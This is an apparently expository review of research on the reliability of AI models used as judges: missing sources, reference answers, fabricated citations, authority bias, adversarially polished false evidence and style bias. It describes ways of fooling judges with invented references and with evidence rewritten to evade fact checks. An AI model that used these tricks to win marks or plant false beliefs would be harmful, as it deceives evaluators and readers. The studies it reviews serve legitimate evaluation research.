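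Judges without a source also flagged correct statements as wrong. In news summaries, Flash flagged 93% of the wrong sentences without seeing the article, but also 80% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer of the wrong sentences (84%) and far fewer of the correct ones (31%), which raised its balanced accuracy to 0.769.

The set-up probably encouraged those accusations, because the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for and Kumar and colleagues pooled the complaints from three runs. With a vaguer prompt, a judge may flag almost nothing, as GPT-4 did when Li and colleagues asked it whether documents contradicted themselves. Changing the prompt can make a judge flag far more or far less, but the judge still can't check statements against the missing article.

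A check for internal contradictions does not make up for the missing source. Adding one to the judge that saw only the answers reduced false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per sound answer, but it also reduced recall from 0.648 to 0.299. Most of the faulty answers misrepresented their sources without contradicting themselves.

The source helped less on some tasks. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, apparently because the judge couldn't use so much text. For translations from English into German and Russian, adding the English original lowered recall by 7 to 11 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the original made the judge focus on the meaning rather than on faults in the translated text.

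### How solid the comparison is

The three authors work for a company, Hosho, and report most of the study's weaknesses themselves. The largest weakness is in how they decided whether a judge had found an error. Judges wrote their complaints in free text, which then had to be matched to the errors that human annotators had marked. In one set of 400 answers, when a small language model did the matching, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. When a stricter program looked only for overlapping quotations, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it, so the source no longer appeared to help.

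The quotation method gives too high a score to a judge that quotes most of the text, because some of its quotations will include an error even if the complaint is about something else. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of judges working from incomplete records, scores them by the reason they give, because a judge can easily flag the right passage for the wrong reason. That is a reason to prefer the first method, but no person checked the small model's decisions. A second model agreed with at least 92% of them on these answers and was noticeably stricter on the news summaries. The results on the 1,100 claims and the F1 comparison deserve the most weight, because neither depends on matching.

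Kumar and colleagues also wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments, but they kept them in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the numerical target and 50 at least went in the predicted direction. Many of the predictions came from the cybernetics of W. Ross Ashby, who argued in the 1950s that a regulator that senses only the outcome can never regulate perfectly. Almost every attempt to use that theory to forecast individual questions failed, but the broad contrast between judges with and without the source held up.

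This evidence covers only three judges, the newest of which is Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna, from a different model family, also judged the work of AI agents better once experimenters restored the missing tool calls to the records. Newer models know more, so they should recognize more false statements without the source, but they still can't know what an unseen passage contains.

### What a judge knows by itself

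Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested what models can check from memory. They had two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4, write news stories with false elements, such as Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers years after his death. They then split the stories into 1,337 claims, checked each one by hand, and asked the models whether it was true.

GPT-4o reached no verdict on 45% of the claims from its own stories, and GLM-4 reached none on 57% of the same claims. When GPT-4o did give a verdict, it was right 91% of the time. It correctly assessed 87% of the true claims but only 38% of the false ones, and left most of the rest undecided. It failed on 80% of claims from local news, such as where a Massachusetts town would hold a rave, and on 39% of claims from national news, counting undecided claims and faulty reasoning as failures. Yao and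 colleagues think the models do better on true and national claims because the training data contain more about them.

These are 2024 models, and some of the stories concerned events too recent to be in their training data. Search results reduced GPT-4o's undecided share to 16%, though its wrong verdicts rose from 5% to 13%. The option of giving no verdict matters for judges in general, because a model that has to mark an essay out of ten can't leave the mark blank when it can't determine whether a claim is true. It has to let the claim pass or mark it down, and either way the reader can't tell that the mark was a guess.

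*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) linked the quality of a judge's verdicts to whether the judge could answer the questions itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test. Six models answered all the questions, and human annotators marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the researchers could compare each judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong.

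The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the annotators when choosing between a right and a wrong answer. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
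| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder to mark for other reasons too, which could explain some of the gap. But giving GPT-4o the human-written answer nearly closed the gap, raising its score from 0.30 to 0.83 on questions it couldn't answer. GPT-4o could evidently compare two answers but lacked the right one. This affected many questions, since GPT-4o had answered only 68% of the finance set correctly. The models tested are old and current ones would answer more of these questions correctly, so the problem now affects fewer of them, but there is little reason to think it has disappeared.

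A judge's own beliefs can also make it less accurate. On a set of factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when it saw the question along with the answer and 0.790 when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues had expected the opposite. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers with the question and 20% without it. The researchers suspect that the question prompted the judge to recall an answer of its own and reject any other. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

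A judge can check a mathematical proof without an outside source, because whether the proof works depends only on the mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used proofs to test how well judges can verify a difficult argument. It includes more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs, usually with two experts per problem and a third to settle disagreements. Seven models marked the same proofs.

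The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, while DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Together with the judges' overall pass rates, these figures imply balanced accuracies of about 0.77 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.74 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.61 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The experts marked down proofs that rested on a false premise or left out a necessary assumption, while the judges often gave them partial credit for a persuasive structure. In one algorithms problem, for example, the model-written proofs assumed without justification that a graph was finite, which made the argument much easier to complete. To catch this error, a judge has to notice that the problem statement doesn't include that assumption.

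Judges were too generous mainly in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, where Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. The models that wrote the proofs also did badly in combinatorics. In complex analysis, several judges were harsher than the experts and penalized valid proofs for skipping routine steps. This pattern fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding but is weaker evidence, because Gonzalez and colleagues didn't compare each judge's verdict on a problem with its own attempt at it.

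Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, with penalties for advanced theorems used without derivation, barely changed the correlation between its scores and the experts', which went from 0.69 to 0.67. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so the pass rates for flawed proofs are probably out of date. The rubric result is likely to hold for longer, because written instructions don't give a judge the ability to follow a proof.

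The problem is worst when the judge knows less than the writer. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines statistical methods that use a small set of correct human labels to adjust for a judge's biases. Its main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Judges are often no more accurate than the model when people want to know whether a new model is better than all earlier ones.

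### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer seems an easy way to give a judge the knowledge it lacks, and it worked very well in Krumdick and colleagues' test. With a human-written reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B model chose about as well as GPT-4o did without one on questions the judge could answer, and much better than GPT-4o on questions the judge couldn't.

The reference has to be correct, though. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human-written references to give a wrong final answer, and tried them on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Average agreement with the annotators was 0.21 with the wrong references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the correct ones. It was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o wrote and people checked, so checking references gave most of the benefit of writing them by hand. Unchecked references are risky. The researchers found that 15 of the references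 GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looked at 26 answers that were wrong according to a standard question set but right according to human annotators. Judges with only the reference answers gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, judging against the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. So an answer that matches the reference is very probably right, but one that doesn't match may be right too.

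The risk is greater where many different answers are acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a human-written summary of each news article as well as the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and it flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. With only the summary, it scored 0.552, no better than with neither text. Repeat runs gave almost the same figures.

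Two good summaries of the same article will include different facts. If a summary correctly states something that the reference summary leaves out, the judge may well call it unsupported, even when the judge also has the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may happen because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article, but they did not test that explanation.

When each question had a single correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 with only the question and the answer to 0.852 with a supporting passage and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is trivial, since a correct answer repeats it almost word for word. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference than with the passage, 88% against 85%.

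An argumentative essay is more like a news summary than a factual question. A model essay on school hours might discuss sleep and grades but not bus timetables, and a judge using it as a reference could mark a pupil down for a true point about buses. This is an inference from one summary dataset and one judge, but it suggests that a list of facts any essay on the subject must not contradict would be safer to give a judge than a model essay.

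### How much of the source, and in what form

A judge with the wrong source can do worse than a judge with none. Kumar and colleagues gave Flash a source of similar length that belonged to a different answer. False alarms rose to 20.9 per sound answer, from 12.4 with no source. Recall also rose, from 0.607 to 0.761, but the judge flagged so much text that some of its complaints matched real errors by luck. With the correct source, recall was 0.923 and there were 7.5 false alarms per sound answer. Hiding that source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall only to 0.873, so extra material does much less damage than missing material.

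A judge may need only a small part of the source. For each claim in an answer, the researchers picked out the three most similar sentences in the source, which made up about 11% of it. With only those sentences instead of the whole source, the judge's recall fell from 0.927 to 0.908, and its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per sound answer. (These false alarm counts are lower than the earlier ones because the judge also had the question and a list of requirements, and the answers came from a smaller set.) This could greatly reduce the computation needed to check a long text against a long source, if a program can find the right sentences.

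Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 but also lowered recall by half a point. Spelling out the requirements an answer had to meet also cut false alarms, by an average of about 3.6 per sound answer, but didn't help the judge find more errors. Asking the judge to restate the source in its own words before judging slightly lowered its accuracy on long documents, from 0.700 to 0.665, although most of the restatements were faithful.

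A small model can judge claims if it has the source. Kumar and colleagues used a small entailment model to link each claim in an answer to sentences that supported or contradicted it, and a program then looked for patterns in those links that signalled an error. On answers written from retrieved passages, the method had about the same recall as Flash (0.927 against 0.915) and raised fewer false alarms per sound answer (5.6 against 7.5). On summaries, which paraphrase their source more freely, it flagged 96% of the false ones but also 92% of the correct ones, so it was little use there. Pupils also put sources into their own words, so the method would probably struggle with essays.

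Apart from the reference summaries, these results come from single runs, mostly with one judge and one dataset. The figures for retrieved passages, including those for citations and the nearest sentences, also depend on the small model that matched complaints to errors.

### When a writer acts on the judge's advice

A false alarm does little harm if it is ignored, but more if a writer revises the text to fix a fault that isn't there. Kumar and colleagues tested this by having the model that wrote the text revise it in response to the judge's complaints. A program, rather than another model judge, then checked whether the revised text met its instructions or gave the right answer, with some help from an entailment model on the factual questions.

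The table gives the share of instructions met or answers right after one revision, with Flash as the judge.

| Advice to the writer | Following instructions | Factual questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the necessary material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, just an order to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
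| From a checker that knows what is wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions test, the uninformed judge's advice led the writer to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements it had already met. When told to revise without advice, the writer fixed 98 failures and broke 56 requirements. Of the 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as unmet. The other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere. In a smaller test with three rounds of advice, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

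The uninformed judge in that test saw the text but not the task, which is unrealistic. In a fairer version, it saw the user's request without the detailed requirements, as if those were in a separate document it hadn't been given. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On the factual questions, the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting passage, as many judges in real use do. The loss there was 4 points, about the same as when the writer was only told to revise, so the judge's advice may not have caused the loss.

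Flash's advice on maths problems made the writer's work slightly worse even when Flash could see the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5's advice improved results on all three tests, by 6 to 16 points, when it had the necessary material, and lowered them on all three when it didn't. The writers were small models, Llama 3.1 8B and, on the instructions test, also Qwen3 14B. A stronger writer might have rejected more of the bad advice. Telling the writer to act on only the judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10 points to 4.

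## Do invented sources and quotations win marks?

The sentence citing the invented study is probably the most impressive in the school essay. It gives two authors, a year, a journal and an exact figure, so the pupil appears to have done some research. An honest pupil who wrote only that later starts seem to help grades would look lazier. If a model judge has authority bias, meaning it favours a text for citing sources or experts, real or not, it will give the essay with the invented study the better mark.

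*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references written by AI models, describes invented references that attach real authors' names to papers nobody published. They are correctly formatted, suit their context and are almost impossible to tell from real ones without an independent check. A model's memory is little help in spotting them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), models had to supply references without searching the web. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were invented and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Recognizing a real reference may be easier than producing one, but a model that invents papers this often probably doesn't reliably remember which papers exist.

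The chairs of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, collected 807 of those references to test CiteTracer, a program that searches databases and the web for each reference and compares the title, authors, venue and year. It flagged 796 of them as fabricated, but on a separate set it also flagged 34 of 1,023 valid references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five other tools and found them useful as an early warning, but the tools misread reference lists, relied on incomplete databases and gave inconsistent results. A missing record is therefore a reason for a person to check the reference, not proof that it was invented. Quotations are easier to check if the source is available, because a program can search it for the exact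 words, as happens in some debate experiments.

Most model judges look nothing up, so what matters is how they treat a reference they can't check.

### The experiments of 2024

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fabricated citations could make model judges less accurate. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adopted that method for CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases. The researchers took 150 pairs of chatbot answers and had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person to insert into an answer. They counted how often the judge's choice stayed the same. For comparison, the judges repeated the task with nothing altered.

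| Judge | Same choice on a plain repeat | Same choice after a fake source | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo looks the second most resistant in the middle column, but it was the least steady judge even without the fake sources, which hardly affected it. With 150 pairs, a gap of five points is only seven or eight verdicts, so Claude's result could be chance too. The effect on the other four judges is harder to dismiss as chance. With every judge, invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented books or quotations did.

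These percentages count any change of mind, including a change against the answer with the fake source. In Ye and colleagues' case studies, judges gave the citations as a reason for their preference, which suggests that changes usually favoured that answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled answers as the work of an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown author. Judges favoured the answers in that order, but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons. So even if a judge's explanation shows no sign of authority bias, a teacher can't rule it out.

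### When references cost marks

Another study from the same year had a contrary result. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), which is mainly about how far judges reward style, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tried to raise a chatbot's score by stuffing its answers with references. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the score depended on how often the chatbot beat a fixed rival.

The researchers first sorted the questions into 11 broad subjects, such as web development or business, collected genuine references for each subject, and added them to the end of every answer. The score fell by 49%. They then chose five to seven references for each question, based on GPT-4's reply to it, and spread them through the answer in the style of an academic paper. The score still fell by 48%. In many cases the judge called the citations "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for the lower score.

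The references in the first test were real, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini could spot fake evidence. The judge was penalizing clutter. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a web page doesn't expect a bibliography, and a list that covers the whole of web development may have little to do with the answer above it. In pupils' essays, though, teachers ask for sources. Feuer and colleagues show that references don't automatically win marks, but their test gives little idea of how a well-placed one would affect an essay's mark.

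The effect also seems to depend on whether the judge can answer the question correctly on its own. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) told five models that an expert, such as a Harvard chemist, endorsed a wrong answer. Average accuracy stayed about the same on three datasets and rose by 8 points on a fourth when the models chose between two chatbot answers. But it fell by 14 points in maths, 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology when they chose among ten options on factual questions.

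The rise of 8 points is doubtful. A good part of it comes from GPT-4o, which went from 0.66 to 0.80. But GPT-4o scored between 0.76 and 0.80 on unaltered pairs from the same dataset in the study's other experiments, so its 0.66 may have been an unlucky run. The losses on factual questions are more reliable. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, started at 94% on the maths questions and lost only 3 points, while DeepSeek-V3 started at 60% and lost 27. However, R1 lost 13 points in chemistry despite starting at 91%. Wang and colleagues looked at its reasoning on one chemistry question and found that it reached the right answer, expressed doubt when it considered the expert's statement, and switched to the wrong one.

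### Fake citations on wrong answers

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a fake citation can make an AI judge prefer a false answer to a true one. The test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with a correct and an incorrect answer to each. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B added one or two invented citations and some academic jargon to the incorrect answer without changing its claim, and made the correct answer plainer and more casual. One question was what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer was that nothing in particular happens, and the incorrect one said "Sokolov et al." had documented in 2021 that phones die.

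The researchers made 500 such pairs, read 50 of them to check that the rewriting had worked, and put the two answers in random order. They asked each judge to pick the factually correct answer and avoid bias. The table shows the share of pairs each judge got right.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning about authority bias | Self-critique | Separate critic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.844 | 0.812 |
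| gpt-oss-120b | 0.712 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.510 | 0.748 | 0.656 | 0.618 |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemma did no better than chance, and even Opus chose the false answer in 106 of the 500 pairs. Yin and colleagues tested seven biases, including preferences for long answers and answers that claim majority support, and all three judges scored lowest on authority.

The citations could have caused this, but so could the poorer writing in the correct answers. The researchers also didn't test the judges on the original answers, which would have shown how many questions they could get right without any rewriting. Their test of confidence bias gives some indication. It drew on the same question set and used no citations, but made the wrong answers sound certain and the correct ones hesitant. Opus scored 0.990, gpt-oss 0.924 and Gemma 0.928, so the judges seem to have been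 able to identify most of the correct answers even when they sounded hesitant. That makes the citations and jargon more likely causes than the poorer writing, although casual wording may affect the judges differently from hesitant wording. Measuring the effect of the citations would require a test that adds them to one answer and changes nothing else.

### Why a warning beat self-critique

The warning was a paragraph in the judge's instructions. It contained a description of authority bias, a reminder that fake citations and jargon don't make an answer more correct, and an instruction not to penalize an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. For self-critique, the judge chose an answer, reviewed its choice for authority bias, and then chose again given that review. With the separate critic, the review came from a small model trained to detect four other biases.

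The warning corrected 62 of Opus's 106 errors, while self-critique corrected only 28. Self-critique made no correct verdicts wrong, and the warning made about three wrong, judging by the totals, so over-correction doesn't explain why self-critique did worse. Yin and colleagues found that the critic typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that the judge had not been biased.

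One question was about which link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer, in its casual version, was that there is probably no link between the vaccine and autism, and the incorrect answer was that Wakefield had documented one. The critic's response mentioned that the paper was fraudulent and that the journal had retracted it. But it concluded that the judge had probably picked the incorrect answer because it addressed the question more directly, which isn't authority bias, and the judge kept its choice.

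That answer is reasonable given the critic's instructions, which were to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to answer no in ambiguous cases. A judge's motive is nearly always ambiguous. It would have been much easier for the critic to say whether the chosen answer was true, and it had in effect already done so. To test whether Opus was reluctant to overrule itself, the researchers also told it that another model had made the choice. Accuracy was 0.834 with that description and 0.838 without it, so reluctance wasn't the problem.

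Yin and colleagues think the warning works better because it acts before the judge has formed a view. Wang and colleagues' results fit that explanation. When they told models to check themselves for bias while judging rather than afterwards, accuracy on chemistry questions with a false expert endorsement rose from 0.39 to 0.55, the same as with no endorsement. A specific warning about authority and other biases raised accuracy to 0.53. On gpt-oss, though, Yin and colleagues' two remedies worked about equally well, so the advantage of a warning may depend on the model.

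These scores can't show whether the warning makes the judge distrust real references too. The answer with citations is wrong in all 500 pairs, so a judge that always picked the answer without them would score a perfect 1.0 without knowing any of the facts. The rise from 0.788 to 0.906 could therefore mean that Opus paid more attention to the facts, or that it became suspicious of references in general, although the warning tells it to ignore whether references are present. In essay marking, the warning could remove the advantage a pupil gets from an invented study, but it could also take credit away from a pupil who found a real one. Separating the two explanations would require pairs in which the correct answer has the citation.

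### A true claim with an invented source

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests true claims as well as false ones. Its test set, AuthorityBench, pairs both kinds with real and fabricated citations, and also presents each claim without a citation. It has 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Seven models responded to the prompts, and another model, Qwen3-8B, which had the correct labels, judged whether each response was false.

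AuthorityBench therefore measures errors in the model's own reply, such as denying a fact. No model gave a mark or chose between texts, so the benchmark can't show whether a fake reference wins marks. It can show whether a reference makes a model more or less likely to accept a claim, which presumably affects the mark.

Every model did worst on true claims with a fabricated citation. GPT-5.4 mini responded falsely to 18% of true claims without a citation and 37% with a fabricated one. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 32% to 47%, and DeepSeek V3.2 only from 13% to 16%. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by nearly 16 points in GPT-5.4 mini. A fake paper attributed to a minor journal had about as much effect as one attributed to *Nature*.

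When the claims were false, fabricated citations reduced errors by up to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but increased them by up to 5 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. They had little effect on DeepSeek.

A citation made the first three models more likely to reject a claim, which lowered their accuracy on true claims and raised it on false ones. This looks like scepticism, the opposite of authority bias. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini became less accurate on both kinds of claim, so the citation seems to have made their judgments less reliable without pushing them consistently towards accepting or rejecting claims. Gemma was also the weakest of Yin and colleagues' judges, but that could be coincidence, since the model versions and the task were different.

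Some of the scepticism may have been justified, because half of the citations came from a different field from the claim, and there is reason to doubt a point of law credited to a medical journal. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. Placement also mattered. Opening a sentence with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, while a bare name and year did the least harm for six. An invented reference in an essay would normally suit its subject, like Harmon and Ellery's sleep journal, so the figures for mismatched citations probably exaggerate how much suspicion it would arouse.

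### Evidence written to persuade

The citations in these experiments are fairly crude, and a writer who wants to deceive can do more than add a name and a date. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate evidence in *The Facade of Truth*. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, some blatant and some subtle, and write evidence for them, such as statements by invented experts or accounts of leaked reports. GPT-4.1 also acted as a reviewer, picking out anything that conflicted with well-known facts. It then rewrote those passages to remove the conflict but keep the misleading point, and repeated the process for several rounds.

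Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating fell slightly from 1.94 with no evidence to 1.72 with the first draft of the evidence, then rose to 3.57 after one round of rewriting and 3.91 after three. Across the models, belief rose by 93% on average. A single piece of polished evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85%.

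More reasoning didn't protect the models. Qwen-turbo's average belief in the same subtle claims with polished evidence was 4.05 when it reasoned before answering and 3.36 when it didn't. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models check whether the evidence is coherent and give less weight to what they already know. The evidence was written to be coherent, so checking it only made it more convincing.

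Human experts also rated the evidence and found 89.5% of it credible, so the models were not obviously being foolish. Someone who reads a consistent, well-sourced account of a recent event and can't look anything up has some reason to believe it. The judge without a source is in the same position here as it was with attendance at Northfield High, except that the writer has now supplied a false one.

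As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a second model describe the deceptive intent behind each piece of evidence and placed that description before the evidence. With GPT-4.1 writing the descriptions, GPT-5's belief in the subtle claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have helped it describe the intent. With GPT-5 writing the descriptions, belief fell only to 3.37. Every claim in the set is false, so, as with the warning about authority bias, the test can't rule out that the remedy might lower belief in honest evidence just as much. The researchers confirmed that a model could identify the intent of about 99% of the evidence, but the categories were direct support, indirect support and opposition, which don't separate deceptive evidence from honest evidence.

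### An experiment that could settle it

Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Feuer and colleagues added references where readers had no use for them, Yin and colleagues added them only to false answers and weakened the competing answers, and Khurana and colleagues measured belief rather than marks. The quality of the fake also seems to matter, since Wan and colleagues' first drafts had no effect and their third drafts nearly doubled belief.

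A cleaner test would need four versions of the school essay, all claiming an 18 per cent rise in grades. One would name no source, one would credit Harmon and Ellery, one would credit a real study with that finding, and one would credit a real study of something else. The rest of the essay would stay the same, and the version without a source would get a neutral phrase of similar length, so that the judge couldn't just be rewarding extra words. Each judge would mark every version several times, both on its own and paired with other versions. A second set of essays would make a false claim about grades, with the same choice of sources except a real study that supports the claim.

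If the invented study and the real one both raised the mark by the same amount, that would be simple authority bias. If both lowered it, the judge would be penalizing references as clutter, as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done. If only the real one raised it, the judge would have to be telling them apart, perhaps because the real study was in its training data. The experimenter could check this by using real studies published after that data was collected. Repeating the experiment with the warning in the prompt would show whether the warning removes the reward for only the invented study or for both. A final run with a search tool would show whether the judge looks up references without being told to, and whether failing to find one lowers the mark.

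## How far does the verdict follow style?

Citations make an essay look accomplished, so the sentence about Harmon and Ellery could win marks even from a judge that never considers whether the study exists. The fake citation would then work as a feature of style, like a confident tone or a neat layout, rather than as part of the essay's substance, which is what it claims and how well it supports those claims.

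Good style and sound argument usually come together, since a pupil who thinks clearly often writes clearly, so experimenters have to separate them artificially. They can do this with the planted-error test, using changes of style as the neutral edits. If they rewrite the school essay in a grander tone without changing its claims, the mark should stay the same, and if they damage the argument, it should fall. In a harder test, the judge compares a plain essay that has a sound argument with a polished one that has an empty argument.

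### Early evidence

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others were correct but written in a language learner's English. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs, in both orders. Wu and Aji converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. They also had GPT-4 repeat the comparisons judging only accuracy.

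| Kind of answer | GPT-4's overall rating | GPT-4's rating for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1482 | 1200 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1206 | 993 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1158 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 861 | 794 |
| Correct, 100 words, with many grammatical mistakes | 771 | 1018 |

In overall judgments, GPT-4 rated a fluent answer with major errors, such as advice to relieve stress with ten cups of coffee a day, above a correct answer in broken English. It also rated an answer with minor errors above a short one. Both rankings reversed when it judged accuracy alone, so GPT-4 could often identify the more accurate answer but gave other qualities more weight.

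The overall prompt asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so a longer answer deserved some credit. The penalty for grammar is harder to justify by those criteria. Expert human judges rated the answer in broken English well above the one with major errors, 1108 to 892, but they rated the short correct answer level with the longer one that had minor errors.

Feuer and colleagues had four judges compare chatbots' answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. On average, the chatbots' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their style scores, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. The researchers concluded that judges implicitly reweight the criteria in favour of style.

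The judges may instead have formed a general impression and filled in the separate scores to match. When Feuer and colleagues analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, its scores for correctness, completeness and style largely moved together. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that judges often conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. The pattern is less consistent in individual verdicts than in averages for whole chatbots. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge's scores on the separate criteria explain between 10% and 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts, depending on the judge. The rest of the variation comes from factors outside the rubric or from chance.

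Feuer and colleagues also altered one chatbot's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The chatbot's score fell by 8% when they made the wording repetitive, 13% when they put an important factual error in each answer, 63% when they compressed the answers, and 96% when they made the tone sarcastic.

The edits behind these figures differed in size, so the figures don't prove, as is often claimed, that judges give more weight to tone than to truth. The sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the factual edit changed one statement in what could be a page of advice. The rubric also asked for a friendly tone, so the judge was right to penalize sarcasm, though perhaps not that much. The penalty for compression is harder to explain, because the rubric asked for conciseness too. Some of it may be fair, since the compressed answers left out helpful tips along with the padding.

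### Three measures for one judge

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of comparison on the same material. They took 600 research ideas from papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Five versions change only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision of the future or sounding more certain. Others remove the support for the idea, introduce a logical flaw or add real substance. A few combine changes, for example by using visionary language to present an idea that lacks substance. Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

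The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how far the scores move when only the style changes:

SBI = average of |score of the restyled version − score of a plain paraphrase|

(The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both terms, but this cancels out.) The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) covers pairs of versions that differ in substance:

SRR = pairs in which the better version scores higher / all such pairs

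The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) covers pairs in which style and substance conflict:

AWR = pairs in which the sound, plain version outscores the weak, showy one / all such pairs

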